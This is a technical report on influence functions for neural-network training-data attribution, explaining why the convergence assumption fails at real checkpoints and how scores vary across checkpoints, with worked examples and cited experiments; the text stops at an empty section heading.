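# Checkpoint choice and non-convergence in influence estimates for neural networks

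## What do influence functions compute, and why do they assume training has converged?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, such as one prediction or the error on one test question. Engineers use it to find mislabelled examples and choose training data. Influence functions are among the best-known attribution methods. They estimate, to first order, how the trained parameters, and hence a prediction, change when the weight of one training example in the loss changes.

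*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces influence functions to statistical work of the 1960s and 1970s on how far a single outlier can pull a regression line. Refitting the line once for every omitted point took a lot of computation, so statisticians looked for formulas that needed less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks, where refitting once per example is impractical for all but very small models.

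The derivation of influence functions assumes that the model's parameters are at a minimum of the training loss. Regression models easily meet this condition, but most deep networks do not, because their training stops while the loss could still fall. Researchers therefore compute influence scores from a checkpoint, the network's parameters saved at one moment of training, and different checkpoints give different scores.

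### The formula

Take $N$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, parameters $\theta$, and a loss $L(z, \theta)$ on each example. Training tries to minimise the mean loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

The question is what would change if one example $z$ were missing. Rather than delete $z$ at a stroke, lower its weight by a small amount $\epsilon$ and follow the minimum as it moves:

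$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) - \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original problem, with solution $\theta^*$. At $\epsilon = 1/N$ the example is gone, since $z$ enters $J$ with weight $1/N$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

The derivation assumes convergence at this step. At $\epsilon = 0$ the equation reduces to $\nabla J(\theta^*) = 0$, which holds only at a converged, or stationary, point. If training stopped anywhere else, the equation is false at $\epsilon = 0$, so the rest of the derivation, which differentiates it, does not apply.

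Differentiating both sides in $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \, \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} - \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. Koh and Liang's appendix derives the same result with a Taylor expansion. The expansion includes the total gradient as a separate term, which they drop because it is zero at the minimum, but the term would remain at an unconverged checkpoint.

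The chain rule carries the parameter change over to the loss on a test example. Removing $z$ means $\epsilon = 1/N$, so

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta(1/N)) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N} \, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The influence score is the right-hand side without the factor $1/N$. Throughout this report, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example helped. Koh and Liang get the opposite sign because they raise the weight of $z$ instead of lowering it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes this difference in a footnote to its derivation.

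Suppose a one-parameter model $\theta$ estimates the mean of 100 numbers under the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, and the mean is 5. The Hessian is 1. For a training number $x = 15$ the gradient is $5 - 15 = -10$, so the formula predicts that removing it shifts $\theta$ by $-10/100 = -0.1$. The exact shift is $485/99 - 5$, or about $-0.101$. For a test number of 6 the test gradient is $-1$ and the score is $+10$, so the predicted rise in test loss is $10/100 = 0.1$. The actual rise is about 0.106. The estimate is slightly off because it is first-order, while dropping an example also changes the curvature a little and the test loss is itself curved. Both errors shrink as $N$ grows.

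The formula requires $H$ to be invertible as well as the gradient to be zero. Koh and Liang ensure that $H$ is invertible by assuming that $J$ is twice differentiable and strictly convex, which means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Every run that goes on long enough then ends at the same $\theta^*$, so there is no need to choose a checkpoint, and the formula doesn't depend on the path the run took.

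Sindlinger and colleagues state the assumption as convergence to a global minimum. The derivation also holds at a local minimum with an invertible Hessian, but the formula then describes only how that particular minimum shifts. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that the effect of a data change along an idealised, continuous version of training approaches the influence-function formula over time, provided that the weights converge to a local minimum fast enough. On that reading, the formula describes the end state of training, which a run that stops early has not reached.

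### What researchers compute on a real network

For a neural network nobody has $\theta^*$, so researchers put a checkpoint into the formula in its place. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to take the gradients and the curvature at the final parameters because the model may not have converged. Nothing in the arithmetic prevents the same substitution at any earlier checkpoint. (Some scores use several checkpoints by design, among them TracInCP, which adds up gradient products along the run.)

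At an unconverged checkpoint, the Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions. Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal so that $H + \lambda I$ has a stable inverse. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this is equivalent to penalizing changes to the parameters from their current values.

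Many implementations also replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that comes from the network's own nonlinearity. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it is still too large to invert directly at scale. For a language model with $10^8$ parameters, the order of magnitude in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, it would have $10^{16}$ entries. They and others therefore use structured approximations, whose errors add to any caused by non-convergence.

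### Checking scores against retraining

The natural way to test a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and measuring what changed. The scores are accurate by this test when the assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

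Retraining a neural network can start from the original initialisation (cold start) or from the already trained parameters (warm start). On a strictly convex loss, both reach the same minimum. A network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the one a run reaches depends on where it starts. Bae and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that influence functions are closer to warm-start retraining, because the formula is an expansion around the trained parameters. Koh and Liang used warm-start retraining in their test on an unconverged convolutional network.

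Leave-one-out retraining also has a practical problem, because removing one example among tens of thousands usually changes the model very little, and changing only the random seed may change it more. So most evaluations now remove many examples at once.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it for one test example, we draw $M$ equal-sized random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output on the test example, with the sign chosen so that higher is better (the negative loss, for instance). We then predict each output without any training by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs across the $M$ subsets, so 1 means they rank the subsets identically and 0 means the rankings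 are uncorrelated. The result is averaged over many test examples.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) retrained between 5 and 100 times on each of 100 subsets to average out the randomness of training, which required up to 10,000 runs for one setting.

LDS compares rankings, so a method whose predicted changes were all ten times too large would get the same score. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the right size. Random variation between retrained models also lowers the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured this noise relative to the signal, the real effect of changing the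 subset. The noise variance was 3.43 times the signal variance for a small image classifier (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10) and 0.19 times for a BERT language model on a question-answering dataset.

Their correction formula, which applies to the ordinary Pearson correlation, implies that with five runs per subset, even perfect predictions would reach only about 0.77 in the first case, compared with 0.98 in the second. An LDS of 0.4 on one task is therefore hard to compare with 0.4 on another. Vary and colleagues also treat the choice of checkpoint as a source of random error in the attributions, in addition to the noise from retraining.

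### Why training stops where the gradient is not zero

The simplest reason training stops before convergence is that its length was fixed in advance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their language models on set budgets of text, from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), giving larger models more text according to a rule for using computation efficiently. Such a run ends on schedule, whatever the gradient is at that point. Training for longer would not necessarily help much. In Koh and Liang's test, a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters was still improving after 500,000 steps.

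Practitioners stop training early on purpose, because past a certain point further training lowers the loss on the training data but raises it on new data. They either stop at that point or keep the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. In the Bae group's 2022 experiments, simple multilayer networks were trained for 1,000 passes over the data, but a two-layer transformer on a standard language corpus was trained for only 10 because it overfitted after a few. The paper uses the term "non-convergence gap" for the part of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining that comes from stopping before convergence.

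Even with unlimited time, a training run has trouble settling on a minimum, because stochastic gradient descent only estimates the gradient of $J$. At each step it averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters against that average, by a distance proportional to the learning rate. At the exact minimum the gradients of all $N$ examples cancel, but those of a random batch generally do not. In the example of the 100 numbers, suppose $\theta$ has reached 5 and the next batch is the single number 15. The batch gradient is $-10$, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 6. With a constant learning rate, the parameters keep jittering around the minimum. Lowering the rate during the run shrinks the jitter, but lowering it too soon stops the parameters before they reach the minimum.

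The jitter would vanish if the network fitted every example so well that each example's gradient was zero. That cannot happen at finite parameters with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it reaches zero only when that probability is exactly one.

The argument can be made exact for logistic regression. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and inputs $x$, Koh and Liang write the gradient for one example as $-\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\, y x$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ is always positive. Suppose some direction $v$ classifies all the training data correctly, so that $y v^\top x > 0$ for every example. Then a step along $v$ from any $\theta$ lowers every example's loss, so the gradient of $J$ is never zero and the loss has no minimum at finite $\theta$. Training can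 raise an example's margin $y\theta^\top x$ from 5 to 10, which cuts its loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045, and the loss would keep falling as the margin grew past 20.

The last layer of a classification network is a model of this type, applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Once the network classifies its whole training set correctly, scaling up that layer always lowers the loss further. A penalty on large weights restores a finite minimum, which is one reason why Koh and Liang's logistic regression behaved so well. Large language models probably differ, because the same words can precede different continuations in the training text, so no network can fit all of it perfectly. They more likely stop short of a minimum because their training budget is fixed.

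When the data allows a perfect fit, the curvature shrinks along with the gradient. In the logistic case, an example with margin $m$ adds to the Hessian in proportion to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. Once the curvature is far below the damping constant $\lambda$, the damped inverse is close to $I/\lambda$, and the influence score is approximately proportional to the dot product of the training and test gradients.

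## What do the scores mean at a checkpoint where the gradient is not zero?

An influence score can still be computed at an unconverged checkpoint, but the derivation behind the formula no longer applies there. We can find out what the score measures by redoing the derivation with a Newton step in place of the minimum. A Newton step fits a quadratic to the loss at the current parameters and moves to the point where the quadratic's gradient is zero, so it can start from any checkpoint with an invertible Hessian.

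### A Newton step from the checkpoint

Let $\theta_s$ be the checkpoint. Write $g$ and $H_z$ for the gradient and Hessian of $z$'s own loss at $\theta_s$, and $\nabla J$ and $H$ for those of the mean training loss. Lowering the weight of $z$ by $\epsilon$ changes the total gradient to $\nabla J - \epsilon g$ and the total Hessian to $H - \epsilon H_z$. The Newton step on the down-weighted loss is therefore

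$$\Delta(\epsilon) = -(H - \epsilon H_z)^{-1} (\nabla J - \epsilon g).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the step is $-H^{-1}\nabla J$. It doesn't depend on $z$ at all. It is where more training on the full dataset would take the parameters, as far as a quadratic can predict. The effect of $z$ is the way the step changes as $\epsilon$ grows, and the product rule gives

$$\Delta'(0) = H^{-1}g - H^{-1}H_z H^{-1}\nabla J = H^{-1}\left(g - H_z H^{-1}\nabla J\right).$$

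The usual formula keeps only the $H^{-1}g$ term of the full derivative, $H^{-1}[g - H_z H^{-1}\nabla J]$. The expression in brackets is roughly what the gradient of $z$ would be if training continued by the step $-H^{-1}\nabla J$ to the minimum that the quadratic predicts. So the full derivative uses $z$'s gradient at that predicted minimum, while the usual formula uses its gradient at the checkpoint, $g$. The two agree when $\nabla J = 0$.

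Koh and Liang give a version of this argument in an appendix. They ignore products of $\epsilon$ and $\nabla J$, which leaves a constant, $-H^{-1}\nabla J$, plus $\epsilon$ times the influence estimate. They offer this as an approximation for parameters close to a local minimum. But it is accurate only if the ignored term is small compared with $g$, and $g$ is small for any example that the model fits well.

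*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the gradient term and derives the same expression with damping added, without assuming that the loss is convex or that the checkpoint is stationary. The derivation requires the damping constant to exceed the size of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, which is a demanding condition for a real network. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in experiments with a ResNet image classifier, where the regularisation constant was of the order of $10^{-4}$. A Newton step goes uphill along directions of negative curvature, so $-H^{-1}\nabla J$ does not describe further training in those directions. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian avoids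 the problem.

### A training run stopped halfway

Suppose four training examples have losses $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - b)^2$, where $b$ is 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their mean $J$ has gradient $\theta - 2$ and Hessian 1, so the minimum is at 2. Gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ with infinitely small steps changes $\theta$ at the rate $2 - \theta$, which gives $\theta(t) = 2(1 - e^{-t})$. Stopping at $t = \ln 2$, about 0.69, leaves $\theta$ at 1, halfway to the minimum.

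Now lower the weight of one example by $\epsilon$ and rerun from 0 for the same time. The parameter stops at

$$\frac{2 - \epsilon b}{1 - \epsilon}\left(1 - e^{-(1-\epsilon)\ln 2}\right),$$

and the derivative of this at $\epsilon = 0$ is $\frac{2-b}{2} - \ln 2$. The first part is half the shift in the minimum, because the run covers half the distance. The second part is the same for every example. It arises because a smaller total weight makes the descent slower.

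Multiplying by the example's full weight, $1/4$, gives the first-order effect of removing it. For $b = 5$ this is $-2.193/4 = -0.548$. Removing the example completely stops the run at 0.405, a change of −0.595. (That keeps the factor $1/4$ in front of the three remaining losses. Averaging over three examples would restore the original speed, and the run would stop at 0.5.)

The table compares these true effects on the stopped parameter with the influence formula, also multiplied by $1/4$.

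| Example removed | Stopped run, first order | Stopped run, full removal | Formula at the checkpoint ($\theta = 1$) | Formula at the minimum ($\theta = 2$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $b = 0$ | +0.077 | +0.081 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| $b = 1$ | −0.048 | −0.054 | 0 | +0.25 |
| $b = 2$ | −0.173 | −0.189 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $b = 5$ | −0.548 | −0.595 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

For $b = 5$, the formula at the checkpoint gives nearly twice the true effect, and restoring the missing term corrects only part of the error. The example's gradient at the checkpoint is −4 and $H_z H^{-1}\nabla J$ is −1, so the bracket is −3 and the estimate becomes −0.75. This equals the formula's value at the minimum, because the loss is quadratic and the Newton step lands on the minimum. Some error remains because the run stopped before reaching the minimum.

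The model fits the example with $b = 1$ perfectly at $\theta = 1$, so that example's gradient and score are both zero. Yet the example pulled $\theta$ up towards 1 throughout the run, and without it the run stops at a lower $\theta$. Evaluating the formula at the minimum instead gives a score with the wrong sign for the stopped run.

The examples have the same order in all four columns. If the model's output is $\theta$ itself, both versions of the formula would get a perfect score on a rank-based measure such as the LDS.

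### Points with the same gradient

Schioppa and colleagues prove exactly what the formula tracks away from a minimum. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the loss is smooth and that the Hessian at $\theta_s$ is invertible, but not that the loss is convex. Then for every small $\epsilon$ there is exactly one point $\Theta(\epsilon)$ near the checkpoint where the down-weighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at $\theta_s$:

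$$\nabla J(\Theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon \nabla L(z, \Theta(\epsilon)) = \nabla J(\theta_s).$$

The right-hand side is constant, so differentiating in $\epsilon$ gives $\frac{d\Theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1}g$ at $\epsilon = 0$. This is the standard derivation with a fixed non-zero gradient in place of zero. If $\theta_s$ is stationary, every $\Theta(\epsilon)$ is a stationary point of the loss at that $\epsilon$. If $\theta_s$ is a strict local minimum, so is $\Theta(\epsilon)$ for small enough $\epsilon$. Where the Hessian is singular, Schioppa and colleagues keep the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the rest.

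The formula therefore describes a move from the checkpoint to a point where the reweighted loss has the same nonzero gradient. In the four-example run, the gradient at the checkpoint is −1. Down-weighting $b = 5$ moves the point with that gradient to $(1 - 5\epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$, which is $-1/3$ once the example is fully removed. The retrained model never goes near $-1/3$, since it stops at 0.405, or reaches 1 if it trains to convergence.

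Schioppa and colleagues note that even at a true stationary point, retraining from scratch is not guaranteed to reach the nearby stationary point that the theorem describes. Because of this and their results on how fast two slightly different runs drift apart, they interpret influence scores as forecasts of what a limited amount of continued training would do.

### An objective that the checkpoint does minimise

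Bae and colleagues instead looked for an objective that has its minimum at $\theta_s$ even if training has not converged, and then asked how that minimum moves when the weight on $z$ is reduced.

Let $f(\theta, x_i)$ be the network's output on training input $x_i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss on that example as a function of the output. The objective uses the Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its own tangent at the checkpoint's output $y^s$:

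$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

For losses that are convex in the output, which includes squared error and cross-entropy, this is never negative and is zero at $y = y^s$. The new objective is

$$\theta_B(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta_s, x_i)\big) - \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2.$$

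The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set, the middle term raises the loss on $z$, and the last term penalises changes to the parameters. With $\epsilon = 0$ only the two penalties remain, and both are zero at $\theta_s$, so the checkpoint is a global minimiser of the objective whether or not training has converged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the construction this way. Bae and colleagues call $\theta_B$ the proximal Bregman response function.

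The standard derivation now works, because its first equation is true at $\epsilon = 0$. It also explains the two usual shortcuts in the formula, the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ and the damping term $\lambda I$. The divergence has zero slope in the outputs at the checkpoint, so the network's second derivatives drop out of the curvature, which is then exactly $G + \lambda I$. The result is $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight the data behind changes to a model's internal activations, accordingly treats this formula as the exact influence on a different object. On this reading, a training example has a large score if giving it more weight changes the measured behaviour a lot while changing the model's other predictions little.

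Bae and colleagues point out that, for squared error and cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the same inputs with the model's own predictions as the labels. In the four-example run all four labels become 1, and the objective without damping is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}(\theta - 5)^2$. Its minimiser is $(1 - 5\epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$, the same path as in Schioppa and colleagues' theorem. The paths match because, when the outputs are linear in the parameters, the mean divergence is $J$ minus its tangent at $\theta_s$, so minimising the objective keeps the gradient of the down-weighted loss constant as $\epsilon$ changes. In a deep network the two paths generally differ.

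### How large is the non-convergence gap?

Bae and colleagues used the Bregman objective to split the mismatch between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. They started with retraining from the original initialisation and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate. Each part is the average distance between the outputs of two successive models on the training set. They trained the base network for a set number of epochs (passes over the data) and retrained from the checkpoint for half as many. They repeated this for 20 randomly chosen examples.

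| Part | What changes at this step | Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | ResNet-20, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts at the checkpoint instead of the initialisation | 57.9 | 4.43 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters near the checkpoint | 30.8 | 4.06 |
| Non-convergence gap | The Bregman divergence replaces the training loss | 61.7 | 4.94 |
| Linearisation error | A first-order estimate replaces the new minimum | 5.0 | 0.001 |
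| Solver error | An approximate algorithm inverts the curvature matrix | 3.3 | 0.002 |

The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the transformer, a small language model trained on a standard English corpus, but it exceeded the warm-start gap (57.9 ± 5.1) by less than that gap's spread. For AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the same handwritten digits as ResNet-20, the non-convergence gap was only 0.12, while the warm-start gap was 13.4. Bae and colleagues also trained a simple multilayer network on a tenth of the digits and found that the non-convergence gap shrank as they increased training from 100 to 9,000 epochs.

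The scores can rank examples correctly even when the gap between outputs is large, because the gap includes the shift from further training, which is the same whichever example is removed. In the Newton step, this shift is the constant $-H^{-1}\nabla J$.

Bae and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in test loss. For ResNet-20 on the digits, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and actual changes was 0.09 for cold-start retraining, 0.02 for warm-start retraining, and 0.81 for the Bregman objective. For the four other networks, the correlations were between −0.55 and 0.45 for cold starts, between −0.28 and 0.51 for warm starts, and at least 0.93 for the Bregman objective.

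The low correlations are noisy because leave-one-out effects are small and there were only 20 examples. The influence formula is by construction the derivative of the Bregman minimiser, so the high correlations of 0.81 and 0.98 show that the first-order estimate and the solver are accurate, but not whether the Bregman objective is the right thing to estimate.

### Koh and Liang's test on an unconverged network

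Five years earlier, Koh and Liang had found a much better match with retraining. They trained a convolutional network with seven sets of convolutional layers on a tenth of the MNIST digits. The Hessian at the checkpoint was not positive definite, so they added a damping constant of 0.01. They then computed scores for a test image and removed each of the 100 most influential training examples in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

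Koh and Liang retrained from a warm start, continuing each run without the example for 30,000 steps (6% of the original 500,000). They measured the actual change as the test loss after retraining minus the test loss before, and they describe no control run that continues on the full data. Each measured change therefore includes the effect of the extra training as well as the effect of removing the example.

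This hardly affects the correlation if further training shifts the test loss by about the same amount in every run, because adding a constant to every measured change doesn't change a Pearson correlation. The shift was probably small anyway, since another 500,000 steps on the full training set lowered the training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12. The correlation of 0.86 therefore supports the Newton-step argument near a minimum, where the scores should match the measured changes up to a constant, but it isn't evidence that the scores predict the effect of retraining from scratch.

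Several differences could explain why the warm-start correlations were so much lower in the 2022 experiments. Koh and Liang used a tiny network and retrained it for a much smaller fraction of the original run. They also tested the examples with the largest absolute scores, which spreads out the predicted changes and makes a high correlation easier to reach than with randomly chosen examples. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

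### Is the effect of further training a nuisance?

Bae and colleagues regard the effect of further training as "simply a nuisance". Their example is a partly trained classifier that separates two classes of points. Removing one point in a corner and retraining moves the whole decision boundary, mostly because the model gets better at fitting all the other points. The influence estimate changes the boundary only near the removed point. They conclude that where non-convergence causes influence scores to differ from leave-one-out retraining, the scores are arguably more useful than the retraining results, and that the scores can be judged against the Bregman objective.

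The four-example run supports their argument. If training continues from the checkpoint $\theta = 1$ without $b = 5$, the parameter doesn't move, because 1 is already the mean of the other three examples. A warm-start test that compares the result with the checkpoint would show no influence for the most influential example. If training continues on all four examples instead, the parameter goes to 2. Removing the example therefore changes the result of continued training by −1.

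This suggests that subtracting a control run would be a simpler remedy than a new objective. In an appendix, Bae and colleagues tested this for a multilayer network on four datasets. They continued training once with the full data and once without the example, then added the difference between the two parameter changes to the checkpoint. The correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on the digits and from 0.05 to 0.69 on a similar dataset of clothing images. The Bregman objective gave higher correlations, 0.98 and 0.91.

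Wei and colleagues consider the case where only the final model is available, as with models that anyone can download. They argue that nobody can then find out what an example contributed during training, but that it is still possible to measure how sensitive the model is to the example. Their gold standard is the difference in output between further training without the example and further training with it, averaged over the random order of the data.

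Subtracting a control and freezing the predictions give different results. In the four-example run, removing $b = 5$ completely moves the parameter by −1.33 under the Bregman objective, while the difference between the two continued runs is −1. Subtracting the control removes the shift that every example shares, but it keeps the effect of changes in $z$'s own gradient as training continues, which is the $H_z$ term that the usual formula omits. The Bregman objective removes both. It seems right to call the shared shift a nuisance, since it gives no information about $z$. The case for discarding the change in $z$'s gradient is weaker, because that change is part of how $z$ would affect the model.

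Other researchers aim to predict the training process itself. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow a model through training, and counts a mismatch between their formula and the actual optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule as an error. By that standard, the usual influence formula would have a large error from the start, because it includes none of these.

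*MathaMAGICal* (2026) defines the influence function as the derivative of the outcome of the whole training run with respect to the data weights, which does not require training to reach a minimum. Its retraining checks resume from a stored optimiser state and feed the data in the same order, so that the model's output varies only with the data weights. The target therefore includes the effect of further training, which does not need to be subtracted. Sindlinger and colleagues also aim to estimate the effect of retraining without the example, but approximate it with the usual formula.

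The choice depends on what the scores are for. Someone looking for mislabelled data in a finished model may not need to predict retraining. In the Bae group's test, a tenth of the training labels were random, and checking the 20% of examples with the most influence on their own loss found over 80% of the wrong labels. The influence formula and the Bregman objective worked about equally well. But the baseline was random inspection, which is easy to beat, so the result is weak evidence on whether the Bregman objective is the best target.

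Someone deciding which data to drop before the next training run needs to know the effect on that run, and here a single checkpoint does not contain enough information to determine it. Suppose the four-example run had started at 0.5 instead of 0 and stopped after time $\ln 1.5$. It would reach the same checkpoint, $\theta = 1$, with the same gradients and curvature, so the influence formula would again give −1.0 for $b = 5$. But the true first-order effect on the stopped parameter would be −0.351, compared with −0.548 in the original run.

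## How much do scores change from one checkpoint to another?

Two runs can reach the same checkpoint by different routes, as the four-example model did from starting points of 0 and 0.5. More commonly, a single run passes through thousands of checkpoints, and the highest-ranking examples often change from one checkpoint to another. Sometimes a score changes sign.

### Checkpoints from the same run

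Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracInCP, which adds up influence across checkpoints, and examined how much those checkpoints differ. They trained an image classifier (ResNet-56) on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 after mislabelling 10% of them. Each mislabelled image got the incorrect label to which a model trained on clean data gave the highest probability. They then ranked the images by self-influence, the influence of an image on its own loss. At a single checkpoint this is the learning rate times the squared length of the image's gradient, and mislabelled images tend to rank high.

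Pruthi and colleagues counted the mislabelled images of each true class in the top 10% of the ranking at the 30th, 150th and 270th checkpoints. The top 10% contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th, so someone checking the data for errors would find different ones depending on the checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the network learns to identify different classes at different times. But the learning rate also fell tenfold between the 30th and 150th checkpoints and a hundredfold between the 150th and 270th, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

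One MNIST experiment used a network of about 240,000 parameters, small enough to add up the gradient products over every training step. For 100 test images, scores from a checkpoint in the middle of the run matched this full sum better than scores from the last checkpoint did. However, steps with large gradients dominate the full sum, so the comparison inherently favors a middle checkpoint, where the loss is still falling. The full sum is also not a result from retraining the network.

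Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, measured influence over windows of training. Their method estimates how much the difference in test loss between a run with an example and a run without it changes during a window. They split each run into early, middle and late stages according to changes in the training loss, and compared the rankings of examples using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

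| Model and dataset | Early vs late | Middle vs whole run | Late vs whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, census data (Adult) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, newsgroup posts | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST digits | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Neural network, census data (Adult) | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Neural network, newsgroup posts | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
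| Neural network, MNIST digits | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

For the neural network on MNIST, a tau of 0.18 means that the early and late rankings agree on about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. The late rankings are also noisy. The early–late tau has a standard deviation of 0.21 over 16 runs.

Logistic regression has a convex loss, so its low correlation of 0.15 on MNIST can't come from the model moving between different kinds of solution. Correlations are low for both models on MNIST but fairly high on the newsgroup posts, so how much the scores change seems to depend at least as much on the data as on the model.

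In a separate test, Xu and Wu picked 256 training examples at random and, at each epoch, repeated the epoch without each example in turn. After they rescaled the effects within each epoch, most examples had a stable influence, with about 67% stable for the network on MNIST and between 65% and 98% across all settings. On MNIST, about 21% gained influence and 10% lost it. This stability is compatible with the low tau if most examples have an influence near zero throughout, because small changes can then reorder them.

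The best stage can also differ between models. Xu and Wu flipped 51 labels in a task of telling 1s from 7s, then used influence to look for them. For a convolutional network, they found an average of 48.7 using the last epoch and 41.5 using the first. The first epoch was better for logistic regression, with an average of 47.9 found compared with 42.9 for the last.

### Changes that come from chance

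Some of the variation between checkpoints has nothing to do with what the network has learned. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by removing noise a little at a time, and training adds a random amount of noise to each image, set by a random "timestep". Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, adapted TracInCP to these models and found that the length of an image's gradient depends heavily on its timestep. Across 50 random images at one checkpoint, the closer an image's timestep was to the one that would give it the longest gradient, the higher its gradient length tended to rank, with a correlation of 0.7.

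One training image in a set of 10,000 artworks became influential at checkpoint 80, when its timestep happened to fall near this maximum. It then ranked among the top examples for test images that looked nothing like it. Xie and colleagues took 500 images with scores close to zero and recomputed the scores using each image's worst-case timestep. The images rose by an average of 4,287 places in the ranking of 10,000.

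Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length. On the artworks, this raised the share of distinct images in the top-ten lists for 16 test images from 29% to 81%. The influence formula also multiplies by the training example's gradient, so one long gradient can dominate its scores too. But dividing by the length loses information when a gradient is long because the example is unusual.

Scores also vary with randomness in the training run. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 1s on 1,000 MNIST images and compared pairs that differed only in their initialisation. For the influence formula, the two networks' scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.02, and their top tenths of examples overlapped by 26%, compared with 10% by chance. For TracInCP, the correlation was 0.78 and the overlap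 was 56%.

Leave-one-out retraining did no better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.04. The task was easy, with accuracy between 95% and 100%, so a single image made little difference. The experiment compares finished networks rather than checkpoints, but it shows how much scores can differ even at the same stage of training.

K and Søgaard conclude that influence should be defined relative to the state of the model. A gradient step on the same example lowers a test loss by different amounts at different parameters, so an example has no single influence score until we specify the parameters. On that view, scores that change between checkpoints are not necessarily wrong, because each may be correct for its own checkpoint.

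### Why the scores change

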